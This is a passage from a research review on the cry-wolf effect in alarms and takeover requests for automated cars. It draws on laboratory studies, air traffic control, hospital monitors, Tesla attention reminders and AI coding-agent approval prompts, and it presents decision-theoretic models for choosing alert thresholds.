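No driver in this analysis had more than two empty requests in a row. Participants probably expected at least one takeover before the end, so each uneventful crossing may have made the next seem more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues think this could have hidden part of the decline. They also noticed early signs of the decline in the videos. After one or two empty requests, a few drivers kept playing for a moment before looking up, and some returned to the game before the car had passed the crossing.

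### Likelihood alarms

A monitoring request in effect grades the danger, since it means that a takeover is possible but not yet needed. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed grading alarms in general. A likelihood alarm has two or more thresholds instead of the usual one, so that moderate evidence of a problem produces a warning and strong evidence produces an alarm. The detector is no better, but people can tell which alerts are more likely to be correct.

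Sorkin and colleagues had people do a tracking task while judging from a display of four numbers whether a signal was present. They found that likelihood alarms could improve how people divided their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to the load. The experiment had only four participants, so it was more a demonstration than a test. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, later found that people with likelihood information might respond to fewer alarms overall but were more likely to respond to the true ones, especially under a high workload.

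In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared alarms with different numbers of stages, using the simulated chemical plant from Manzey's experiments. Forty-four students each dealt with 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, while also ordering chemicals. They could not check whether an alert was true, but they knew the predictive value of each colour. All three systems were equally sensitive and issued 68 alerts.

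| System | Colour of alert | Number issued | Predictive value | Number answered (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with more stages made fewer wrong decisions because they repaired fewer sound containers, but they did not miss significantly fewer faulty ones. Judging by the figures in the table, this may be because students with three stages ignored about 40 yellow warnings, which would have included about 12 real faults, while those with two stages ignored about 30 red alarms, which would have included about 13. The grading mostly changed which alerts people ignored. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that grading may even increase the cry-wolf effect overall while shifting it to the warnings,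 where ignoring an alert is more often correct.

As in Manzey's experiment without checks, the equal penalties made ignoring doubtful warnings the best policy, but a driver who ignored a 29% chance of a collision would be reckless. Drivers can usually look, and people treat doubtful warnings differently when they can check them. In a 2014 experiment with 60 people in the same simulated plant, those who could not check repaired the container after 31% of warnings. Those who could check checked after 92% of warnings and accepted most of the red alarms without checking. They also completed more orders than people who had an ordinary alarm and the same chance to check. Each check gave a definite answer, which a quick look at a busy road may not.

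The benefit of extra stages may come partly from a stricter threshold. Students with four stages treated yellow almost like green, so the system in effect became an ordinary alarm that sounded less often. A later experiment, also with 60 students, included such an alarm, with a predictive value of 69%. The alarm failed to flag about seven of the 30 faults, but students who used it still missed fewer faults than those with any other system because they answered practically every alarm. Nearly a third of the containers were faulty, however, so the result may not hold where intervention is rarely needed.

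Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from adding a middle level to a simple on-off alert. In their cockpit experiments, the display turned amber, or a voice said "traffic", when another aircraft would pass close to the three-mile limit that defined a conflict. Pilots detected conflicts no better with this middle level than without it, and in the first experiment their tracking was slightly worse (an average error of 282 compared with 265). The middle level added little information because about half of its alerts were true, and about half of all the aircraft were on a conflict course anyway. Grading alerts is useful only if the levels differ enough in predictive value to justify different responses.

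### Firm advice and stated probabilities

People may forgive a false warning more easily if they were told it was uncertain. Bolton and Katok (2018) tested this in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* with a game in which students chose 100 times between paying for protection and risking a loss of 100 tokens. The chance of a loss averaged 50% but changed every round. Some students saw only the probability for that round, some saw only a recommendation to pay or take the risk, some saw both, and some saw neither. The recommendation was always the choice with the better average result.

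When protection cost 75 tokens, the best choice without a forecast was to take the risk, so a recommendation to pay worked like an alarm. Students who saw only the recommendation followed it 62% of the time. Students who saw only the probability paid in 88% of the rounds where paying was best, and those who saw both paid in 82%. The recommendation alone did slightly better when it supported what people would have done anyway (86% compared with 81%).

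Wrong forecasts made students less willing to depart from their usual choice later. In the fitted model, each wrong forecast lowered the odds of following advice to do so by about 9% when students saw only a recommendation, and by about 5% when they saw the probability. Bolton and Katok call all these errors false alarms, but their count also includes rounds in which the forecast favoured taking the risk and a loss followed. The difference therefore reflects a general loss of credibility, not only the effect of needless warnings.

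Stating a probability reduced the loss of credibility but didn't eliminate it, even though an uneventful round doesn't prove a 76% forecast wrong. A monitoring request probably also loses some credibility when the crossing is empty, although that doesn't prove the request wrong. Drivers also have less time to interpret a percentage than students at a computer, so a car would probably have to express likelihood through a few distinct signals.

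### Whether the problem only moves to the first stage

Responding to a monitoring request is much less of a burden than taking over, but ignoring one is also usually less serious, because a takeover request will follow if there is a real need. Both *k* and *L* are therefore smaller in Meyer's rule, so the lighter burden alone doesn't mean that drivers should keep responding to monitoring requests that are rarely needed.

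Suppose that a needless takeover does 10 units of harm, a needless look at the road does 1, and ignoring a real hazard altogether does 1,000. Answering a takeover request is then worthwhile if its predictive value is above about 1%. If the monitoring request is the driver's only warning, looking up is worthwhile above about 0.1%. If a reliable takeover request always follows, ignoring the monitoring request only makes the driver less ready, a harm of, say, 50 units, and the threshold rises to about 2%. A driver who trusts the takeover request may therefore have less reason to answer the monitoring request, even though looking up does little harm.

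There is some evidence of a cry-wolf effect at this stage. In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016) studied 34 volunteers in a moving simulator that notified them when the automation was working less well than usual but could still drive. According to Lu and colleagues, the effect appeared when these notifications came often and required no response.

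The move matters less if drivers still respond fully to the takeover request, because they are then roughly where they would have been without the first stage, apart from the annoyance of some extra signals. In the chemical-plant experiment, students with three stages answered all 16 red alarms while ignoring most of the yellow warnings. This is encouraging because their distrust of one signal did not spread to the other. However, the students knew the exact odds, whereas drivers would have to learn from experience that one request is more reliable than the other.

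Ignoring a monitoring request is dangerous if designers have shortened the time allowed for a takeover because they assume the driver is already watching, or if the sensors miss the hazard and no takeover request comes. In Lu's third drive, drivers responded to the monitoring request, but some still failed to brake. Drivers therefore need to look up and also understand that they may have to act without a takeover request.

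### Explanations after a takeover request

An explanation might help with a puzzling request in the same way that a visible cause helps with an unnecessary one. Körber, Bengler and Prasch tested explanations in *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?* (2017). Forty people in a simulator each experienced three takeovers, whose causes ranged from obvious to hard to recognise. Half of the participants were told afterwards why the car had requested a takeover.

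People who received explanations felt they understood the system and its requests better, but they did not trust it more. Acceptance was equally high in both groups before and after the drive. In the group without explanations, trust did not fall after the takeovers, so there was little lost trust for an explanation to restore. In the group with explanations, trust fell after a takeover caused by road works. Körber and colleagues don't establish why, but the explanation may have drawn attention to the car's inability to handle an ordinary obstacle.

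These findings concern ratings rather than responses to later requests, and the requests had real causes. A system can explain a request by saying that a lorry drifted and then straightened up, but the honest explanation for a phantom obstacle is that the sensors made an error. Explaining a request as a sensor error made no clear difference in DEKRA's second experiment.

Telling people in general terms how a system decides may not help much either. In a second experiment with 118 students, Bolton and Katok explained how they calculated the recommendations. The students did not follow the advice significantly more often, although wrong forecasts did somewhat less damage. Explaining a car's limits before the first drive, as in the 2019 simulator experiments, may protect trust better.

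Wrong explanations can also slow drivers down, as the unreliable robot did in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues. If a car mistakes a bridge for a stationary vehicle, it will probably give that vehicle as the reason for its request. A driver who looks up and sees a clear road then has evidence against both the request and the explanation.

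## Observations of false alarms and needless requests in working systems

Air traffic controllers and nurses work with unreliable alarms for years, and their mistakes can be fatal, whereas people in laboratory studies use such alarms for an hour or two and lose only a few points if they ignore a real one. Researchers have looked for the cry-wolf effect in these workers by matching alarm logs with radar tracks, voice recordings and video. These workplaces differ in how much harm an ignored signal can lead to and in how easily the worker can check the signal.

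| Signal | Who responds | What ignoring a real one can cost | Can the person check independently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert in air traffic control | Trained controllers | A collision | Yes, on the radar display they are already watching |
| Bedside monitor alarm | Nurses, often with several patients | A patient's life | Only by going to the room |
| Attention reminder in a partly automated car | Private drivers | A crash, or loss of the system for the rest of the trip | Yes, since they know where their hands are |
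| Approval prompt from an AI coding agent | Software developers | Deleted or leaked data | Yes, by reading the command |

None of these signals is a takeover request. A controller who gets a conflict alert is already in charge, like a driver who gets a collision warning. A nurse who hears an alarm from the corridor is more like someone watching a film in an automated car, because both have to stop what they are doing before they can find out what is wrong.

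### Air traffic control

A conflict alert means that software predicts two aircraft will come closer together than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the radar tracks surrounding 497 such alerts at five US centres that handle aircraft between airports. They used the tracks to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path and how soon, and whether the two aircraft came too close.

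In a study of air traffic controllers, about 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true alert or respond to it late, and their aircraft came too close to each other no more often. A longer version of the study, which counts 495 alerts, found that controllers at these centres left more alerts unanswered overall, but not more true ones.

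The students in Dixon's study responded much more slowly when their aid had a similar share of true alerts. Controllers have the advantage of already watching the aircraft. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert, which left them nothing to check. However, a comparison of five centres has only five data points, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned an analysis after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) matched 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said to pilots. Controllers made no response to 62% of the alerts at en route centres and 44% at facilities that handle traffic near airports. None of the unanswered alerts led to an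 operational error, such as letting aircraft get closer than the rules allow. When controllers responded, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of the alerts were so brief that either the controller must already have resolved the conflict or it had resolved itself.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts were nuisances, which met the software's criteria but gave the controller no useful information. The estimate seems to combine unanswered alerts with those that came after the controller had acted. At en route centres, for example, 62% of alerts went unanswered and 67% of the remaining 38% came too late to be useful, for a total of about 87%. A year later, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, put the en route figure at 62%, apparently counting only the unanswered alerts. Published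 rates of unneeded alerts at en route centres range from 47% to 87%, partly because researchers disagree about how to count an alert for a real conflict that the controller has already dealt with.

Controllers in West Africa have had a much worse system. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, had three experienced controllers review all 315 short-term conflict alerts from an upper-airspace centre over 11 months of 2023. Only two were true, a predictive value of 0.6%. In 229 cases, the system had shown one aircraft as two because the aircraft's radar position did not match the position it broadcast. Another 29 involved no real aircraft. The other 55 involved two aircraft a safe distance apart, and the researchers blame these largely on controllers closing flight records before the aircraft had left their airspace.

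In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said they examined these alarms before acknowledging them, and seven said they simply suppressed them because there were so many. Nineteen of the 26 also said the false alarms increased their workload. Like most of these controllers, Manzey's students kept checking, but at least a tenth of the students' alarms were true.

No incidents occurred during the 11 months. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers anticipated conflicts using other, more accurate tools, including one that warns of conflicts further ahead. The seven controllers who suppress the alarms depend on those tools to detect conflicts. The records include only two true alerts, too few to show much about how quickly controllers would respond to a real one.

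The January 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and a passenger jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington has renewed concern about frequent alerts. The conflict alert first sounded 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, according to the US accident investigator, the NTSB (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the tower had received nearly half a dozen such alerts that evening. The controller told the Army crew to fly behind the airliner but never gave them a formal safety alert.

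In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wilson (2026) calls desensitisation "a concern" at the tower, where alerts were common and looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict. But the controller was doing two jobs at once and expected the helicopter's crew to avoid the jet by sight. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* also describes the FAA's failure to act on data showing repeated close encounters near the airport. With so many contributing causes, we can't tell from the accident whether earlier alerts had affected the controller's response.

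### Why better operators can seem to have worse alarms

Meyer and Bitan argued in *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings* (2002) that an alarm may look unreliable in the records because the person using it is skilled. Suppose that two controllers use identical equipment and that 100 real conflicts develop in each one's airspace. Each also receives 50 alerts about aircraft that would have passed safely. One controller notices most conflicts early and resolves them before an alert is due.

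| | Less skilled controller | More skilled controller |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts resolved before an alert is due | 20 | 80 |
| True alerts | 80 | 20 |
| False alerts | 50 | 50 |
| Predictive value | 62% | 29% |

The detector's alerts have a lower predictive value for the more skilled controller, although the detector is the same. The difference can look even larger if alerts sound after a controller has given an instruction but before the aircraft has turned. If this happened in all 80 conflicts that the skilled controller resolved early, and the researchers counted those alerts as unneeded, they would calculate a predictive value of 20 in 150, or 13%.

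This makes comparisons between workplaces hard to interpret. If false alerts slow controllers down, but the centres with the most false alerts also have the most skilled controllers, that skill could hide the harm, and a comparison like the one by Wickens and colleagues would find no effect. The bias can also go the other way. The true alerts that reach a skilled controller concern conflicts that the controller did not resolve early, and these may be unusually difficult. Slow responses to them could look like a cry-wolf effect even if earlier false alerts did not cause the delay.

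Experimenters avoid these problems by assigning false-alarm rates at random, but no one would give some airports extra false alerts for research. Lerner and colleagues varied the rate of alarms in people's own cars, but those alarms were only prompts to check a light. Carmakers could run a more realistic test by giving otherwise identical cars slightly different thresholds for takeover requests, as long as every setting was safe.

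Early action by drivers is less of a problem for research on takeover requests, because a driver absorbed in a film is unlikely to notice a hazard before the car does. It matters more for monitoring requests, because a driver who looks up, sees a slow lorry and takes over at once may prevent the takeover request that would have followed. The log would then show a monitoring request with no takeover request after it, even though the monitoring request worked as intended.

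### Hospital monitors

Hospital staff call desensitisation to alarms "alarm fatigue". In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named it the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms. Little direct evidence existed at the time that alarm fatigue changed how nurses responded. To look for such evidence, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours (*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*).

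One hospital study counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Only 13% of alarms about patients' condition met this standard in intensive care, and 1% on a general ward. The non-actionable alarms included false ones, for example when a child's movement disturbed a sensor, and correct ones that needed no action.

The researchers then studied 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, timing how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a door or window. Most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse could not judge the alarm from a distance. The table groups the alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient's equipment had given in the previous two hours.

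| Unit and recent non-actionable alarms | Alarms timed | Median response | Time to answer 75% of alarms | Modelled response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| General ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
| General ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
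| General ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

According to the statistical model, nurses took about three times as long to respond in intensive care, and twice as long on the ward, when there had been 80 or more recent non-actionable alarms. These delays are much longer than the second or so found in laboratory experiments. On the ward, however, the median response time was shortest in the group with the most alarms. The delay in that group came from the slower responses, as a quarter of alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer. Nurses may have answered some alarms promptly and decided that others could wait.

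The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may also have more work to do, and might respond slowly for that reason alone. Some children move more and so set off more false alarms, and a nurse who knows the child may reasonably treat those alarms as less urgent. The researchers also sought out patients with high alarm rates, and the alarms in the highest group probably came from only a few patients.

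People who respond more slowly to alarms overall may still respond just as quickly to important ones. Nearly all the ward alarms needed no action, so most of the delays were in responding to alarms that could safely wait.

A larger 2017 study by the same group, covering 100 patients and 38 nurses over 551 hours in one unit, did adjust for several of these differences. It found no link between recent non-actionable alarms and response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). This suggests the earlier association may have been due to other factors, including workload.

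Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* lists some factors that did matter. Nurses responded faster if they had only one patient, if they had already responded to an alarm from the same patient, or if no family member was at the bedside. They became slightly slower with each hour of the shift. Nurses with less than a year's experience were faster than the others, who may have become desensitised over the years or may have learned which alarms could wait. The study can't separate these explanations because the researchers didn't assign nurses' levels of experience.

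Nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but under a minute when the alarm was actionable. The hospital concludes that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. They responded fastest to alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms, so part of this skill may be knowing which patients are at risk and which kinds of alarm signal danger. The comparison may also slightly overstate their skill, because an alarm is more likely to lead to treatment if someone arrives while the patient still needs it. The 2015 definition of actionable partly corrects for this by including alarms that staff did not witness but should have acted on.

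Nurses may also learn to wait because many alarms stop by themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) describes a newborn unit in Kenya where monitors produced 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A driver can't wait out a takeover request in the same way, because the whole takeover may have to happen within ten seconds.

Questionnaire results are more worrying than response times. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, a 2024 survey, links non-actionable alarms and reduced trust to greater self-reported alarm fatigue. But questionnaires record how nurses feel, and a nurse who is tired of alarms may still respond to the urgent ones within a minute.

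### Attention reminders in Tesla cars

Tesla's Autopilot is a partial automation system (SAE Level 2). It steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout. If the car doesn't detect the driver's hands, it shows a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver doesn't respond, it adds one tone, then two. Finally, it slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

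*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 14 people new to partial automation who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. Drivers ended 98% of the reminders at the first, silent stage.

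| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

First-stage reminders became 26% more frequent, while escalated ones became 64% less frequent. Drivers had learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel and when they had to respond. They spent more time on other activities around the reminders, and took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended than in the first week. A month of frequent reminders therefore made them rely on the system more but did not slow their responses.

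Many of these reminders would have seemed false to the driver. Autopilot detects turning force on the wheel, so a driver with a hand resting on it can still get a reminder. Drivers had a hand on the wheel for 52% of the first-stage reminders that the researchers could classify. This share fell during the month because drivers took their hands off more often, which made more of the reminders necessary. Meyer and Bitan's argument applies in reverse, since less careful drivers received more accurate reminders.

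Response times did not improve as the reminders became more accurate, as might be expected if needless reminders slow people down. But drivers were also becoming more used to the system and more involved in other activities, which could have cancelled any improvement. The researchers measured response time only when drivers' hands were off the wheel, so the figures don't show how people reacted to the reminders that seemed false to them.

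Drivers also had a strong reason to respond whatever they thought of the reminder, because ignoring it could lock them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Prompt compliance is therefore weak evidence that they trusted the signal, as it is with a takeover request that switches the automation off. Even so, four drivers were locked out a total of 16 times, one of them 12 times. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder appeared. Some of these drivers may have thought they were already complying.

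Responding to these reminders takes much less effort than a takeover. Drivers only have to nudge the wheel, which they sometimes did with a knee, so they can easily comply without paying attention to the road. During first-stage reminders, drivers looked at the road 56% of the time, down from 77% just before, mostly because they were looking at the car's display. So a needless reminder can briefly distract a driver who was already watching the road.

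### Approval prompts from AI coding agents

AI coding agents are programs that write and run code for a developer, and many ask for permission before running a command. A developer may approve a dangerous command out of habit without checking it, which is the equivalent of ignoring an alarm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Users of its Claude Code agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announces an automated check to replace most prompts. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate is not a problem in itself. To see whether people catch dangerous commands, the company also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection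 rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with a run of harmless prompts making people less careful. Tiredness could have contributed, and the testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects with their own data at risk.

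## Models of the best threshold when false requests lower compliance

Designers usually have to choose a request threshold before anyone has measured how people will react to the false requests it produces. Decision theory gives a simple rule for choosing the threshold if people always comply with requests. If false requests make people ignore later ones, the best threshold is higher than this rule gives, sometimes much higher. Much of the theory comes from weather forecasting, where agencies face a similar choice about when to issue warnings.

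### The cost-loss rule

Let *C* be the cost of responding to a request, which the person pays whether or not the request was needed, and let *L* be the loss if a real need goes unmet. Assume that a response always prevents the loss. If the situation needs the person with probability *p*, a request costs *C* and silence has an expected cost of *pL*. The system should therefore issue a request whenever

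$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. Meyer's threshold for the driver, *k*/(*k* + *L*), looks different only because it leaves out the cost of responding when a response was needed.

When *L* is large, the system should be very sensitive. If an unmet need is 100 times as bad as a response, the system should issue a request whenever the probability of a need is above 1%, even if the great majority of its requests are false.

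The rule assumes that people always comply, but a constant rate of non-compliance would not change it. If people answer a share *q* of requests, whatever the threshold, a request has an expected cost of *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*. This is less than *pL* exactly when *p* is above *C*/*L*, as before. Driver inattention alone is therefore no reason to make a system less sensitive. The best threshold changes only if the threshold itself affects compliance, as the cry-wolf effect implies.

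### Compliance that depends on the threshold

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added this effect to the cost-loss rule. They begin with Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the ratio of cost to loss (*C*/*L*) is $60/$600, or 0.1. Under the rule, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his cries might then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

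In the model, an agency issues a warning when the forecast probability exceeds a threshold *p*<sub>w</sub>, and people act on a share *q* of warnings. Let *c* be *C*/*L*, and let *r*(*p*) describe how often each probability is forecast. The average cost, as a fraction of *L*, is

$$J = \int_0^1 r(p)\,p\,dp + qc\int_{p_w}^1 r(p)\,dp - q\int_{p_w}^1 r(p)\,p\,dp$$

The first term is the loss if nobody ever acted, the second is the cost of acting on warnings, and the third is the loss that those actions prevent. If all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, this becomes

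$$J = \tfrac{1}{2} + qc(1-p_w) - \tfrac{q}{2}(1-p_w^2)$$

With a constant *q*, the cost is lowest at *p*<sub>w</sub> = *c*, the ordinary rule. Roulston and Smith then assume that *q* = *p*<sub>w</sub>, a simple way to make compliance rise as the threshold rises and false alarms become a smaller share of warnings. The best threshold becomes

$$p_w^* = \frac{2c + \sqrt{4c^2 - 6c + 3}}{3}$$

When *c* is very small, the best threshold is about 58%. With *c* at 0.01, raising the threshold from 1% to 58% cuts the average loss by about 37%.

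This function assumes that compliance falls very steeply as the share of false warnings rises. When all probabilities are equally common, the share of warnings that are false is (1 − *p*<sub>w</sub>)/2, so compliance equals one minus twice that share and reaches zero when half the warnings are false. By contrast, Dixon's students still accepted nearly all true alerts when 44% of all alerts were false.

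Roulston and Smith therefore also tried a more flexible function,

$$q = p_w^{\lambda}$$

where λ is the strength of the cry-wolf effect and zero means full compliance. They also allowed high probabilities to be rarer than low ones, and found the best thresholds numerically. With *c* at 0.01, a higher threshold helped most when λ was about 0.2 and high probabilities were fairly common. The best threshold was then about 30%, and it cut costs by more than half compared with a threshold of 1%. Under this function, people answer about 79% of warnings at the higher threshold and 40% at the lower one.

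The benefit was below 5% when people were very intolerant of false alarms and high probabilities were rare. Such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which the agency can rarely give. This case may be relevant to automated cars, where drivers rarely need to take over, if drivers are that intolerant.

The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the cost-loss rule. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it, but for rare events this may require a λ above 3. They had no measurement of λ and call the relationship between threshold and compliance "poorly understood". They recommend that forecasters publish probabilities and let users decide. This is hard to apply to takeover requests because a driver has little time to weigh a probability. A carmaker that chooses a threshold instead is making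 an assumption about compliance, even if unintentionally.

### Memory and lead time

*Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) took an earlier, broader approach, combining models of the signal, people's response and the consequences. In this approach, people's response depends on their memory of how good earlier alerts were. Designers can use it to optimise both the threshold and the system's sensitivity, accounting for the extra time to act that a lower threshold gives people.

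In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell later explained the trade-off with a smoke alarm. People may switch off an alarm that is too sensitive, but if it is not sensitive enough, the fire may grow too large before they act. Even a simple model therefore needs to include how often the hazard occurs and how much harm it does, how readily people respond given the system's record, and how well they use the time the alert gives them.

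In Roulston and Smith's model, any response prevents the whole loss, but a driver who responds to a late takeover request may still crash. Suppose an early request gives drivers enough time to prevent 95% of collisions when they respond, but they respond only 70% of the time because so many requests are false. Suppose a later, more accurate request gets a response 95% of the time but leaves enough time to prevent only 70% of collisions. Both systems would prevent 66.5% of collisions.

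Paté-Cornell adds that misses also reduce trust. A designer who raises the threshold to protect the system's credibility may therefore lose some of that credibility through the extra misses. In the simulator experiments, misses lowered trust more than false requests did.

### A worked example

The cry-wolf effect can change which of two thresholds is better. Suppose, for illustration, that the person is needed in 10 of every 1,000 moments, that *C* is 1 and that *L* is 100. A sensitive setting issues 10 true requests and 90 false ones. A strict setting issues 8 true requests and 8 false ones, and misses the other two moments when the person is needed.

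With full compliance, the sensitive setting is better because its total cost is 100, all of it for responses. The strict setting has a total cost of 216, with 16 for responses and 200 for the two misses.

Now suppose that compliance falls in proportion to the false-request share *f*:

$$q = 1 - wf$$

Here *w* is the strength of the cry-wolf effect. The false-request share is 0.9 at the sensitive setting and 0.5 at the strict one. If everyone ignored every request, the cost would be 1,000 at either setting. Full compliance lowers the cost by 900 at the sensitive setting and by 784 at the strict one, so the costs are 1,000 − 900*q* and 1,000 − 784*q*, each with its own value of *q*.

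| Strength of effect (*w*) | Compliance, sensitive | Compliance, strict | Cost, sensitive | Cost, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100 | 216 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 95% | 181 | 255 |
| 0.28 | 75% | 86% | 327 | 326 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 75% | 505 | 412 |
| 0.8 | 28% | 60% | 748 | 530 |

The sensitive setting is better when *w* is below about 0.28, despite its 90 false requests, and the strict setting is better above that, despite its two misses. The best threshold therefore depends on how strong the cry-wolf effect is, even when designers agree about the detector and how bad each error is.

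The result does not depend on the straight-line formula. The strict setting does better if its compliance rate is more than 900/784, or about 1.15, times the rate at the sensitive setting, whatever causes the difference.

Raising the stakes favors the sensitive setting only up to a limit. If *L* is 1,000 instead of 100, the ranking of the two settings changes at a *w* of about 0.39. This crossover never rises above 0.4, however large *L* becomes, because at higher values of *w* people answer more true requests at the strict setting than at the sensitive one. A designer therefore can't justify a very low threshold by the severity of a collision alone.

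A driver who followed Meyer's rule would answer every request at both settings, because even a predictive value of 10% is far above the 1% needed to justify a response in this example. The example therefore applies to people who respond less often than the rule recommends.

### Estimates of the cry-wolf effect

The ideal way to measure *w* would be to give similar drivers different shares of false takeover requests, then record who answers the same true request, leaving the automation on until they act. No experiment described so far has done all of this.

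Laboratory results imply very different values of *w*. Manzey and colleagues found that when 90% of alarms were false, students who couldn't check the alarms responded to 16% of them, which implies a *w* of about 0.93. When students could check, *w* was close to zero. When they could check but had an extra task, they ignored most alarms, which implies a *w* above 0.55. The strength of the effect evidently depends on the situation as well as the person, so a value from one workplace or vehicle may not apply to another.

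The straight line is also only an approximation. Among the students who couldn't check, the response rate rose steeply between 50% and 70% true alarms. If drivers' compliance also changes suddenly, a small change in threshold could have a large effect near the point where it changes and almost none elsewhere.

People who can check whether an alarm is true also respond differently to true and false alarms, but the example uses one compliance rate for both. If drivers at the sensitive setting accepted 93% of true requests and 35% of false ones, as Dixon's students did, the cost would be about 111, compared with 216 for the strict setting with full compliance. However, drivers might do worse than those students when only 10% of requests are true.

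Field evidence on weather warnings is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter, tested whether differences in false-alarm rates across the United States affected deaths and injuries. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022) report in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* that the tornado study found more casualties in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. They also cite studies that found no significant effect, and one in which people who thought false alarms were more common took more protective action.

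A survey of 640 students by Jauernic and van den Broeke, also cited by Sawada and colleagues, shows how hard it is to turn such results into a threshold. The odds that a student would take shelter fell by nearly 1% for each percentage point of perceived false alarms. If 90% of people would respond with no false alarms, about 78% would respond when 90% of warnings were false, which implies a *w* of about 0.14. If only 50% would respond with no false alarms, about 29% would respond at the same false-alarm rate, which implies a *w* of about 0.47 relative to that 50%. The same survey result therefore gives values of *w* on both sides of the crossover in the worked example.

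Manzey and colleagues recommend binding orders to answer every alarm where operators can't check alarms and misses are much worse than false alarms. Such orders would reduce *w* to zero if everyone obeyed, but carmakers can't give them to private drivers.

### Drivers' decisions about a car's suggestions

The 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues come closer to measuring a response function for cars. Drivers rated, on a scale from −10 to 10, the gain or loss from each combination of decision and correct suggestion. The table gives the average ratings for avoiding a possible collision.

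| Driver's decision | Avoiding is right | Not avoiding is right |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Do not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

These ratings imply a threshold for following the car. If the car suggests avoiding a collision and is right with probability *p*, avoiding has the higher expected value when

$$5.57p + 0.25(1-p) > -3.96p + 2.77(1-p)$$

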